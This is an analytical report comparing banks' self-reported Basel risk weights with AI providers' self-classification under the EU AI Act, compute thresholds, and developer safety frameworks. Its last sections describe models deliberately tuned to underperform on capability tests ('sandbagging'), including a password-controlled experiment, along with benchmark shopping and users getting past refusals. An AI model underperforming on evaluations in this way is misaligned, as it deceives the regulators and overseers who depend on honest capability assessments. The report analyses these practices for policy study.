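The broadest study is also the most open to innocent explanations. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, followed 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010, all of which eventually received approval to use internal models. After approval, banks' risk-weighted assets fell on average from 51.5% to 48.6% of total assets. This raised the average bank's ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

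Regulators intended part of that fall. In the German data, loans still under the standardised approach had an average risk weight of 61.6%, and the Basel formula would have given the same loans 59.0%. This suggests an intended discount of 2.6 percentage points, close to the whole fall that Mariathasan and Merrouche measured, though theirs covers all of a bank's assets. The average fall is therefore weak evidence of gaming. The better evidence is that risk weights fell most at weakly capitalised banks. Mariathasan and Merrouche's results also varied with the strength of supervision.

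Banks' reported risk may also fall because their portfolios become safer. Low risk weights for safe assets should encourage banks to buy them, as regulators hoped. Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to allow for this by controlling for the types of loan that each bank held. Few banks publish that breakdown, and in the remaining 148 observations the overall effect lost its statistical significance when they also controlled for the year, though it remained among weakly capitalised banks. At best, this partly rules out safer portfolios as the explanation. The German and American studies rule it out fully for the loans they cover, because two banks that lend to the same company face the same risk of its default.

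Risk weights should differ between countries where default and recovery rates differ. A mortgage is safer where courts let the lender sell the house quickly, and a bank in a country with few bankruptcies ought to report low PDs. But national differences cannot explain why banks report different PDs for the same borrower in the same year. They matter more for LGD, which also depends partly on a bank's own skill at recovering money, so Plosser and Santos concentrated on PDs. In their data, LGD estimates had no significant link with a bank's capital.

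Banks may also have underestimated risk because they fitted their models to good years. Basel II arrived in Germany after a long calm period, so models built in good faith could have failed in 2008. However, the same banks predicted defaults among their standardised loans quite well during that recession, and a bank-wide failure to foresee it would have affected both groups of loans. Begley and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem in trading by comparing banks within the same quarter.

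A related possibility is that regulation made the models rigid. Banks could change their interest rates at will, but frequent departures from an approved model drew supervisors' attention, so interest rates might have reflected new information sooner than estimates of the probability of default did. Behn and colleagues reasoned that, if so, banks with more freedom should have produced better estimates. They found instead that risk weights tended to be lower and losses higher under the advanced approach, where banks also estimate loss given default, than under the foundation approach. They had too little data to confirm this as rigorously as their main results.

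Internal models did improve on the old rules in measuring risk. In Germany, the approved models were better at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not than the models still awaiting approval. Economists writing on the economic research site VoxEU concluded from European lending between 2008 and 2014 that internal ratings had captured the rise in credit risk. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still give all of them default probabilities that are too low, and the capital requirement depends on the level as well as the ranking.

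Mariathasan and Merrouche examined the level of reported risk at banks that failed, merged under pressure or needed a public rescue between 2007 and 2010. Reported risk rose before the trouble at banks without approval for internal models, as it should have. It did not rise at banks with approval, and it fell at the weakly capitalised ones, though they acknowledge in their VoxEU summary, *Capital adequacy and hidden risk*, that this fall was not statistically significant. They also checked whether weak banks had bad models by looking at the share of their loans that later became impaired (unlikely to be repaid in full), which did not rise after approval. This suggests the banks' low risk figures were not honest errors, unless weak banks were also slow to admit that loans had gone bad, which the two economists concede is possible.

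Competition for borrowers could also explain the gap in the German study. Suppose five banks estimate a company's PD honestly, and their errors scatter around the truth. The most optimistic bank needs the least capital for the loan, so it can make the best offer and win the business. The register then fills up with optimistic estimates, although no bank has cheated. This would explain why the gap is concentrated in new lending. It fits the interest rates badly, since a bank that won clients through optimism should have charged them less than its rivals, not more. Behn and colleagues cannot exclude such unconscious adjustments, but they read the interest rates as a sign that the banks knew they were underreporting. In either case, the banks hold too little capital.

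Much of the disagreement between banks is legitimate, including the half of the variation in risk-weighted assets that the European Banking Authority traced to balance sheets and regulation. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve data to compare banks' estimates of the probability of default (PDs) for the same loans. They linked the disagreement to differences in models and private information as well as to incentives. Loans on which the banks disagreed more carried higher interest rates, so the disagreement partly reflected real uncertainty. These findings limit how much of the variation can be blamed on gaming, but they do not measure how far banks underestimated risk overall. If every bank cut its PDs by a quarter, the proportional differences between banks would hardly change, so comparing them would not reveal the cut.

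### How large the effect is, and what remains disputed

The estimates differ largely because they cover different things. The fall in Mariathasan and Merrouche's data is equivalent to 5.6% of risk-weighted assets, averaged over everything the bank owned and including the discount that regulators intended. The German correction of 12.5% to 17.5% applies to the median company loan. The American figure of a third compares banks at opposite ends of the capital range, and the German figure of 76% comes from replacing every PD with the default rates of five troubled years. For an ordinary company loan, the 12.5% to 17.5% correction is probably the most useful estimate. It is large enough to matter for a bank with little spare capital, but far too small to amount to a collapse of the capital rules.

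The evidence that banks with thin capital underestimate risk more is firmer. Studies found this pattern in German company loans, American syndicated loans, trading risk and the 21-country sample, and in two of these studies it holds when a bank is compared with itself. The result makes economic sense because a bank close to its minimum capital gains most from a lower risk estimate and finds new capital hardest to raise. It is also a problem for regulators, because the estimates are least reliable at the banks where they matter most.

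In their 2025 review of this research, Behn and colleagues conclude that large banks' use of their discretion lowered equity and amplified risk across the financial system, as the 2008 crisis showed. They favour strong equity requirements and simpler measures such as the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights.

It is still unclear whether simpler rules would do better overall. The 2021 paper makes no claim about the net effect on welfare. Internal models may have brought capital charges closer to the relative risk of individual loans, and the extra lending may have helped some borrowers. Those benefits would have to be weighed against the harm from thinner capital cushions. Banks can also manipulate simple measures. Mariathasan and Merrouche cite work by the economists Huizinga and Laeven in which banks overvalued their real-estate assets, so even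 a ratio without risk weights could make a weak bank look sound.

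## How providers classify their own AI systems as high-risk or not

Under the EU AI Act, a provider decides whether its product is high-risk by answering a series of questions rather than by estimating its risk. It determines whether the product is an AI system, what its intended purpose is, and whether the Act lists that use as high-risk. A listed use is high-risk unless one of four exceptions applies, and no exception applies if the product profiles people. A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasons and register the product.

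The questions come from Article 6 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online edition that predates the Digital Omnibus, gives the original wording, which does not define terms such as "narrow procedural task". The Act therefore required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December, so providers have only the draft to work from.

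### What the product is and what it is for

Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A program that has learned from past hiring which applicants to prefer is an AI system, but software that rejects every applicant without a driving licence because a programmer wrote that rule probably is not.

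The provider's own documents determine a system's intended purpose, but under the European Commission's draft, a vague description does not avoid high-risk classification. If a provider presents its product as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A general office assistant that can rank CVs would be high-risk unless its provider clearly ruled that use out.

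A disclaimer does not count if the marketing contradicts it, so any limit on use has to be clear, concrete and the same in all materials. If a customer uses a product in a way that its maker clearly excluded, this is misuse under the Act and does not change the product's tier. But a customer who gives a product a new, high-risk purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties.

### Listed uses

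Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice (together with elections). Within each area, only the listed uses are high-risk. For recruitment, these are targeting job advertisements, analyzing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.

The same technique can be high-risk or not depending on who uses it. The European Commission treats a program that matches CVs with vacancies as high-risk when recruiters use it to rank applicants. A similar program that helps a job seeker find suitable vacancies, or tailor a CV to one of them, is not on the list of high-risk uses because the job seeker controls it and the employer never sees the results.

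A provider cannot cite human review as a reason why its system is not high-risk, because the Act requires human oversight of every high-risk system. One of the Commission's examples is a matching tool whose scores recruiters may override. It is high-risk because the scores are still a primary input to the decision.

### The four exceptions and the profiling rule

A system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk tier if it meets any one of four conditions, together called the Article 6(3) filter. The table lists these conditions, with examples adapted from the Commission's draft.

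| Condition | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as useful or less useful for a decision |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
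| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the legal provisions that bear on a case | Recommending how to decide the case |

A provider whose system meets a condition does not have to show separately that the system is harmless. The European Commission accepts that some risk may remain. To compensate, it reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and requires in every case that the system not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the conditions could exempt fewer systems than many providers expect.

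The condition on past decisions is the most permissive. A system that finds an odd result may lead an official to reverse it, provided that the official had already completed the first assessment and then properly reviews all the evidence again. The other conditions require the system to stay further from the substance of the decision. Human involvement can help a provider show that its system only files papers or tidies up finished work, but having a person sign off the system's recommendation does not make it a preparatory task.

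The draft's rule against splitting a system into modules also applies here. If one module extracts data from job applications, another compares the applications with the job description and a third ranks them, the first module loses its exemption because the system as a whole influences key aspects of the decision. The rule extends to AI agents that work through linked actions. A function remains eligible for exemption if it is separable and does not feed the outputs that shape a decision, such as a tool that only sends appointment reminders.

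A system that profiles people cannot use the filter, even if it meets one of the four conditions. A system profiles people if it processes personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability, health or economic situation. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgment or prediction. The Commission illustrates the difference with two tools that look for inconsistencies in hiring. One analyses anonymised records of past decisions and qualifies for the filter. The other also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk even though it does not profile the applicants.

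### Records and registration

A provider that uses the filter must complete a written assessment before it sells the system. The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the intended purpose, explain why the use is on the Annex III list, state which condition applies and why, and explain why the system does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, and the Commission encourages customers to check the entry before they buy.

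A provider owes the assessment and registration under Article 6 only if it accepts that its product has a listed use. Similar products can be classified differently. In the draft, software that converts CVs into a common format may be a preparatory task, which the provider has to document and register, while software that only displays an applicant's unaltered employment history may fall outside the list. A firm that wants to avoid attention therefore has a reason to decide that its product is not listed, and authorities will find that product harder to trace.

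### Two versions of a CV tool

Suppose a company sells two editions of the same program. The filing edition extracts each applicant's education and past jobs from their CV and stores them in a database that recruiters can search. The ranking edition also scores how well each applicant fits the job description.

Both editions are AI systems because both use a model that infers what the text of a CV means. The company sells both for recruitment, and both analyse job applications, a use listed in Annex III. The filter exempts only the filing edition. The European Commission gives a nearly identical system as an example of an exempt one, since it has a limited function and no material effect on who gets the job. The filing edition extracts facts without judging the applicant, so it does no profiling. The company documents its assessment, registers the product and has none of the high-risk duties.

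The ranking edition fails every condition. A score is a value judgment, so the task is not narrowly procedural. No human has yet assessed the applicants, so the program neither improves finished work nor checks past decisions. Scoring a particular applicant is a specific evaluation, which goes beyond preparation. Even if the company could argue that the program met one of the conditions, it would still be high-risk, however much discretion the recruiter keeps, because it uses a person's data to predict how well they will do a job, which is profiling.

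The boundary between the editions is less firm than this suggests. Another of the Commission's examples is a tool that searches online profiles and CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience and technical skills, and produces a shortlist. That tool is high-risk, and none of the exceptions applies. Yet a recruiter who types "five years' experience, Java" into the filing edition's search box also gets a list of matching people. A company could gradually improve the search function, adding synonyms and then sorting by relevance, without reaching an obvious point at which it had to reclassify the product. The draft also describes the task in the filing example as narrow and procedural but cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. This is probably a slip, but it matters because a provider has to register the condition it relies on.

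### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission first proposed to abolish the registration of filtered systems. Parliament and the Council kept it, which the final regulation describes as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they shortened the entry. The European Commission's amended *Annex VIII* requires the provider's details, the system's name, its intended purpose, the condition relied on and whether the system is still on the market. It no longer requires a short summary of the grounds for the exemption or a list of the member states in which the provider sells the system, both of which appear in the law firm Mishcon's copy of the original annex.

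An entry for the filing edition might now state that the product organises CVs and performs a narrow procedural task. A journalist or a rival firm could see this claim but not the argument for it. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but they have to know which ones to ask for. A national authority can also no longer tell from the entry whether the product is on sale in its country. The change appears to spare providers little work, since they must write their reasons down anyway.

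The missing summaries could matter when the Commission considers changing the filter conditions. Article 6 obliges it to delete a condition if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain protection, and allows it to add conditions if similar evidence shows that more systems are harmless. Several thousand short explanations from providers would have been an easy source of such evidence.

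The Omnibus also narrowed the other route into the high-risk tier, which covers regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, and their safety components. A system falls under this route only if the law on the product requires a check by an outside body. Since the amendment, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift does not qualify on that ground.

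However, a component still counts under the new definition if its failure would endanger people, whatever its purpose, so the lift software would be high-risk if a fault in it could move the lift while the doors were open. The amendment therefore narrows the definition less than the list of excluded functions suggests, although the provider again makes the first judgment about what a failure could do. In June, before the amendment, Osborne Clarke found that the Commission had interpreted the product rules broadly in its draft guidelines, covering more systems than businesses had assumed. The final guidelines will have to fit the new definition.

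The AI Act now leaves it to the Commission to write requirements that match its own into the separate machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. An AI safety component in an industrial press can still be high-risk under Article 6, but most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly.

The new dates affect classification too. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, the Act covers it only if its design later changes significantly. For listed uses, the delay gives providers 16 more months to launch a product under the old conditions. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. For most other software, the advantage may not last because vendors often rewrite their products. But the provider will be the first to decide whether a new version counts as a significant change.

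### Lawful ways to a lighter tier

A launch just before the cut-off would be legal, and so are several other ways to reduce the burden. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) catalogue ways a firm can save money by following the letter of the AI Act while acting against its purpose. They call this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion. A firm can try to leave the Act's scope, fit into one of its exemptions or move to a category with fewer duties. The Act was too new for them to find many cases, so they argue largely from precedent. Chrysler, for example, imported its 2001 mini-cruiser as a passenger car for a tax advantage, then removed the rear seats to make it count as a light truck under easier environmental rules.

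A firm could try to avoid the Act by using what Yew and colleagues call a human veneer. The Act's definition of an AI system requires a machine with some autonomy, so the firm could put a person between the program and the result and argue that a program which only gives advice people may ignore has no real autonomy. The harm might remain, because people tend to rely too much on such advice. The researchers compare this with American medical device rules, which some firms can arguably avoid by having a medical professional review the software's output.

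The argument that a CV tool falls outside the definition of an AI system looks weak. The definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations and requires only some independence from people. A program that ranks 300 applicants before anyone opens the list has that independence. The European Commission's statement that human involvement does not affect classification concerns the Annex III list, so it does not settle whether a tool meets the definition. But several of the draft's high-risk examples are tools that only advise, and they could not be high-risk unless they were AI systems.

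Yew and colleagues also examine the exemptions for open-source releases and scientific research. As a precedent, they cite Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international whaling rules. The Commission's draft covers only high-risk classification, so it does not change these exemptions. A recruitment vendor would gain little from them, because the open-source exemption does not extend to high-risk systems and a product that employers use to choose staff would be hard to pass off as research.

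A more promising route is to recast the product as a general-purpose model, which has different duties, and let customers build the recruitment tool. Under the draft, a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk tier by offering a finished assistant for every purpose without mentioning hiring, because unrestricted claims include high-risk uses. But the draft does not stop a vendor that clearly and consistently excludes hiring. If an employer then adapts the product to rank applicants, the employer can become the provider and take on the duties, even if it is small and has no technical staff. After the Omnibus, the original vendor must normally help such a customer with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

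### Whether the filter is a loophole

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at the University of Oxford, objects to the filter because providers apply it to themselves. Yew and colleagues report that she places it among the Act's "ambiguities, enforcement gaps, and loopholes", and they cite other scholars with the same complaint. Words such as "narrow", "preparatory" and "materially" describe matters of degree, so providers have ample room to judge their own systems optimistically.

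The European Commission defends the filter as a deliberate way to keep the rules proportionate in each case. Annex III describes areas of use so broadly that, without exceptions, it would cover software that schedules interviews or confirms receipt of applications by email. The Commission gives both as examples of exempt systems, and it is hard to see whom the full high-risk duties would protect if they applied to either. Lawmakers also attached conditions to the exemption, including the written assessment, registration and the power of authorities to reclassify a system.

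Both sides have a point, and the profiling rule reduces their disagreement. Most tools that judge people in hiring, lending or policing profile them, so their makers cannot honestly use the filter. Providers have more room to claim an exception for software that handles documents, such as the papers in a visa application, where a small change can make the software select evidence rather than just file it. Abolishing the filter would be a poor response to Wachter's objection, but restoring the summary of grounds to the public register would partly meet it and require only a paragraph from providers.

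### Canada, South Korea and the United States

Canada's federal government replaces some of this judgment with a scored questionnaire. Before a department uses software to make or support administrative decisions about people, it must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns a fixed number of points to each answer. The total, as a share of the maximum, determines an impact level from I (up to 25%) to IV (above 75%), and higher levels bring stricter duties. A department whose safeguards earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points may deduct 15% from its score, so a system at 55% would fall from level III to level II. Departments publish their results.

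The government writes the questionnaire and the department answers it, much as the regulator fixes the formula for loans under the Basel rules and the bank supplies the inputs. A department can still give optimistic answers, but it cannot reinterpret the categories. It also has less motive than a company to understate risk, since it is part of that government. Private firms selling to private customers do not have to complete the questionnaire.

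United States federal agencies also classify their own uses of AI. Under a White House budget office memorandum of April 2025, a use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. It can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, much as in the European draft. The memorandum lists uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, but an agency may conclude that a particular system with a listed use does not meet the definition. The classification therefore depends largely on what officials regard as a principal basis.

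South Korea's rule is closer to the European one because it applies to companies. Its framework law on AI took effect on 22 January 2026 and defines high-impact AI through a list of areas that includes hiring and loan decisions. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it may ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. A European provider can put questions to the Commission's service desk or a national authority, but Article 6 does not provide for a formal ruling it can rely on. The Korean confirmation should help companies that are unsure, but it will do less to restrain those that want the lighter classification, because asking is optional.

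## How developers of general-purpose models place themselves in a tier

A model that can both translate contracts and write code has no single intended purpose, so the questions used to classify a CV tool don't help much. Lawmakers use two other methods for these general-purpose models. One is to count the computing operations used in training and compare the total with a legal threshold. The other is to have the developer write its own scale of dangerous capabilities and place its model on it.

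In the EU, the amount of computation used in training usually decides whether a model enters the upper tier, called general-purpose models with systemic risk. The developer's own risk scale then governs many of the safeguards. California and New York have a similar arrangement with a higher compute threshold. In all three places, the developer counts the compute and scores the risk.

### The trigger of 10^25 operations

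The AI Act defines systemic risk as risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could have a large effect on the EU, for example because very many people use the models or because they could damage public health or security. A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to establish before anyone has tested the model, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform.

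The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The provider also loses the exemption from some documentation duties that the Act gives to open-source models.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the procedure but do not bind providers or courts. The provider estimates the model's total training compute before starting the main training run, since it has reserved the chips by then. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, so the notification may arrive months before the model is finished. The provider gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it made the estimate. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold does not notify the Commission,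 but it must keep tracking its compute because later training can raise the total above the threshold.

The provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof and should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission accepts the argument only if it manifestly calls the presumption into question. Good safeguards are not a valid argument, because a dangerous model that has them still belongs in the upper tier. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees, they end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

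The rule for general-purpose models is stricter than the Article 6(3) filter, which providers apply themselves, because the developer of a large model stays in the upper tier until the Commission removes it.

However, the standard for release from the tier changes over time, because the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and does not treat "high-impact capabilities" as a fixed level. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would probably have ranked among the leaders in 2023, but a developer that trained the same model today could reasonably argue that it lags far behind the current leaders. The Commission would weigh how far the model exceeds the threshold. Even so, such models could gradually leave the tier without anyone misclassifying them, although the arrival of better models does not make them harmless.

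The Commission can also put a model in the upper tier itself. If a provider fails to notify it of a model above the line, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties apply from the moment the model qualified. It can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In that case, the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision, so a developer that stays just below the line has no upper-tier duties until the Commission acts. After six months, the provider may ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

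The Commission has been able to take these decisions since 2 August 2025 but could not enforce the duties until a year later. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers in the upper tier. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have already checked whether their models meet the criteria.

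### What belongs in the count

Providers must generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The European Commission gives examples of what they must count and what they may leave out.

| Counted | Left out |
|---|---|
| The main training run and the provider's own later fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
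| Training any existing weights that the provider merges or builds on | Training a larger model that teaches this one |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Research and failed experiments |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. If the data is public, the developer counts none of that computation, since it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. A developer can therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data. The Commission does not say whether publishing only the samples used in training would be enough.

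Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The provider must count the compute used to generate those outputs if they are private, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Shortly before the guidelines appeared, Yew and colleagues warned that developers could use distillation to produce models that fall below the threshold but perform nearly as well as larger ones, and the counting rules appear to allow this.

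In its guidelines, however, the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one main training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. A small model distilled from the provider's own large one might therefore count as a version of the large one and belong in the upper tier, but the guidelines do not resolve this.

Fine-tuning by the original provider counts throughout the model's life. Another company that fine-tunes the model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

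Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, and a customer trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 operations, which is over the 10^25 threshold. But on a literal reading neither company has upper-tier duties, because the developer's own model stayed below the threshold and the customer used less than a third of the original compute (about 2.7 × 10^24). The Commission calls the one-third rule only indicative, so it could still hold the customer responsible if the model's capabilities changed significantly.

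Compute used to run a model does not count toward the threshold, except where the developer uses it to produce training data. Many models can solve harder problems if they work on each one for longer, so two models with the same training count can differ in what they can do for a user with a large budget. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a compliance guide that many large developers follow, asks them to consider the computing resources available for running the model when they assess risk. The compute available to run a model can therefore affect its risk assessment, but it does not affect whether the developer has to make one.

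### A model near the line

Suppose a company trains a language model with 250 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most large language models of the standard design, the Commission suggests a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is C = 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The main run therefore takes 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24 operations. Later fine-tuning adds 0.4 × 10^24.

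A larger model, with a trillion parameters, generated some of the training text. It produced a trillion tokens, and the company kept the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training takes, so generating all trillion tokens adds 2.0 × 10^24 operations.

| How the company counts | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| As the guidelines require, with private synthetic data | 1.14 × 10^25 | Upper |
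| As the guidelines require, after publishing all the synthetic data | 9.4 × 10^24 | Lower |
| Leaving out the discarded text, contrary to the guidelines | 9.6 × 10^24 | Lower |

Every row describes the same model. If training the larger model took 9 × 10^25 operations, no row includes them, although they account for some of the smaller model's ability.

A company can also estimate its compute from its hardware:

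C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the company actually used. Suppose the company ran 10,000 chips for 25 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the figure the Commission uses for one common type of chip. At 50% utilisation, which the Commission assumes in its own examples, the total is 1.07 × 10^25 operations. At 45%, it is 9.6 × 10^24. The company should be able to determine its actual utilisation from its logs afterwards, but it has to make its first estimate before training.

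The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, provided that the estimate reflects the provider's best judgment. An honest estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 would be acceptable even if the true figure were 1.28 × 10^25. The provider would still have to notify the Commission once it learned that it had crossed the threshold.

This leeway matters mainly to companies some way behind the leaders. A developer that trains with 10^26 operations cannot get below the threshold by arguing about utilisation, though it could distil a smaller model.

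A low count is harder for an authority to check. Providers in the lower tier must normally keep technical documentation on training and hand it over on request, but providers of open-source models are exempt as long as their models are in that tier. The Commission can still ask them for information if it suspects that the count is wrong.

### Scales that developers write themselves

The provider of a model in the EU's upper tier must assess and reduce systemic risks. It can show that it does so by signing the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. The European Parliament notes that only official technical standards would give a provider a legal presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

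Signatories write a safety framework, which must define and justify tiers for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks and describe the safeguards for each tier. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

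The Code regulates how companies define their tiers more than how much risk the tiers allow. The thresholds must be clear and measurable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), and the company must explain how they guide its decisions. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. They also have to estimate the safety margin that the law firm Gilbert + Tobin says they must allow before release for gaps in their tests and for the chance that users get around their safeguards.

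California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This compute threshold is ten times the European one. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but the law does not prescribe any. Catastrophic means, roughly, that the model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

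New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

These American laws bind developers to their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vaguely. A company that promises specific tests and a numerical threshold is easier to sue than one that promises to evaluate its models appropriately. The laws also require developers to publish their frameworks, but this counteracts the incentive only if readers notice the vagueness and care about it.

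### How a model gets its level

Companies assign a level mainly by testing what a model can do. They choose tests for a dangerous skill, try to get the model to perform at its best and compare the score with a threshold, and then someone in the company decides the level. For example, if a framework places a model in its upper level for cyberattacks when the model can break into most small company networks without human help, the company might build 20 simulated networks to test this.

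A company first chooses which tests to run. A model may be excellent at one part of a task and poor at another, which Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) call a "jagged" profile in *Risk Tiers*. If the 20 networks all run old software of a kind the model handles badly, its score will be low but accurate. Yew and colleagues call such selective testing "benchmark shopping" and compare it with fairness research showing that a program could search systematically for a measure by which a questionable decision looked fair. A company may also skip some tests. The Code allows it to reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and a template framework from the evaluation organisation METR (2025) has a heading for "similarly safe or safer models". The company is the first to judge whether its new model is similar.

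**Elicitation** means drawing out a model's full ability, for example with better prompts, software tools, extra training or repeated attempts. Suppose the model breaks into each network on one attempt in ten. With one attempt per network, it should get into about two of the 20. With ten independent attempts per network, it has a 65% chance of getting into each one and should get into about 13. Attackers can often retry easily, which supports using the second figure. But a well-defended network may lock an intruder out after a few failures, so a company could defend using the first in good faith.

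Caputo and colleagues note that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A company that spends a week on elicitation will probably get a lower score than one that spends three months, and both can report their results truthfully. The score also depends on which version of the model the company tests. A version trained to refuse harmful requests may fail because it refuses, and its score then gives little information about what it can do when a user gets past the refusals.

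A developer can go beyond optimistic judgment and lower a model's score by adjusting it to underperform on a test, which Yew and colleagues call "sandbagging". They cite an experiment in which researchers used a password to control how well a model scored, and they compare sandbagging to the devices Volkswagen fitted to its cars to reduce emissions during official tests. A developer that sandbagged a test and reported the score as the model's real ability would be deceiving its regulator, whereas one that stopped elicitation early would be much harder to fault.

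A model's level also depends on what the tests have to show. Suppose the model broke into 13 of the 20 networks. If the framework assigns the upper level only when tests show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds more than half the time, the model needs at least 15 successes to reach that level, so it stays in the lower one. If the framework instead assigns the upper level unless tests show with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than half the time, six or more successes put it in the upper level. Any score from 6 to 14 leads to opposite results under the two rules, though both use the same threshold of one half.

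Companies face a similar choice of baseline when they measure how much a model helps people. A biology test might compare novices who solve a laboratory problem with the model's help to novices who use only an internet search. If the comparison group may also use last year's models, the new model's contribution looks smaller. Five generations of models that each raised the novices' success rate by ten percentage points would raise it by 50 points in total, but comparing each model with the previous one would never show more than ten. A company can reasonably answer that a new model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere, which is true as long as the older models remain available.

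Finally, people in the company interpret the evidence and choose the level. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign separate responsibilities for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risk. This should make it harder for one executive to approve a model without proper scrutiny. But when a score is close to the threshold, the people who decide also know that the upper level might delay the release or require expensive security.

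### Changing the framework before a threshold

A developer can also keep its model in a lower tier by redefining the higher one. CSET argues that defining the tiers in advance prevents companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release, and AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* similarly presents this as a limit on their discretion. The Code makes such adjustments more noticeable but does not rule them out, because signatories may update their frameworks.

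Suppose early tests in March suggest that a model due in September will succeed on 12 of the 20 networks. In May, the company could change the definition of the upper level from "small company networks" to "company networks with active defenders". It might have a good reason to do so, because defended networks are a better guide to real attacks. The model would stay in the lower level, and the company would have kept every promise in its current framework.

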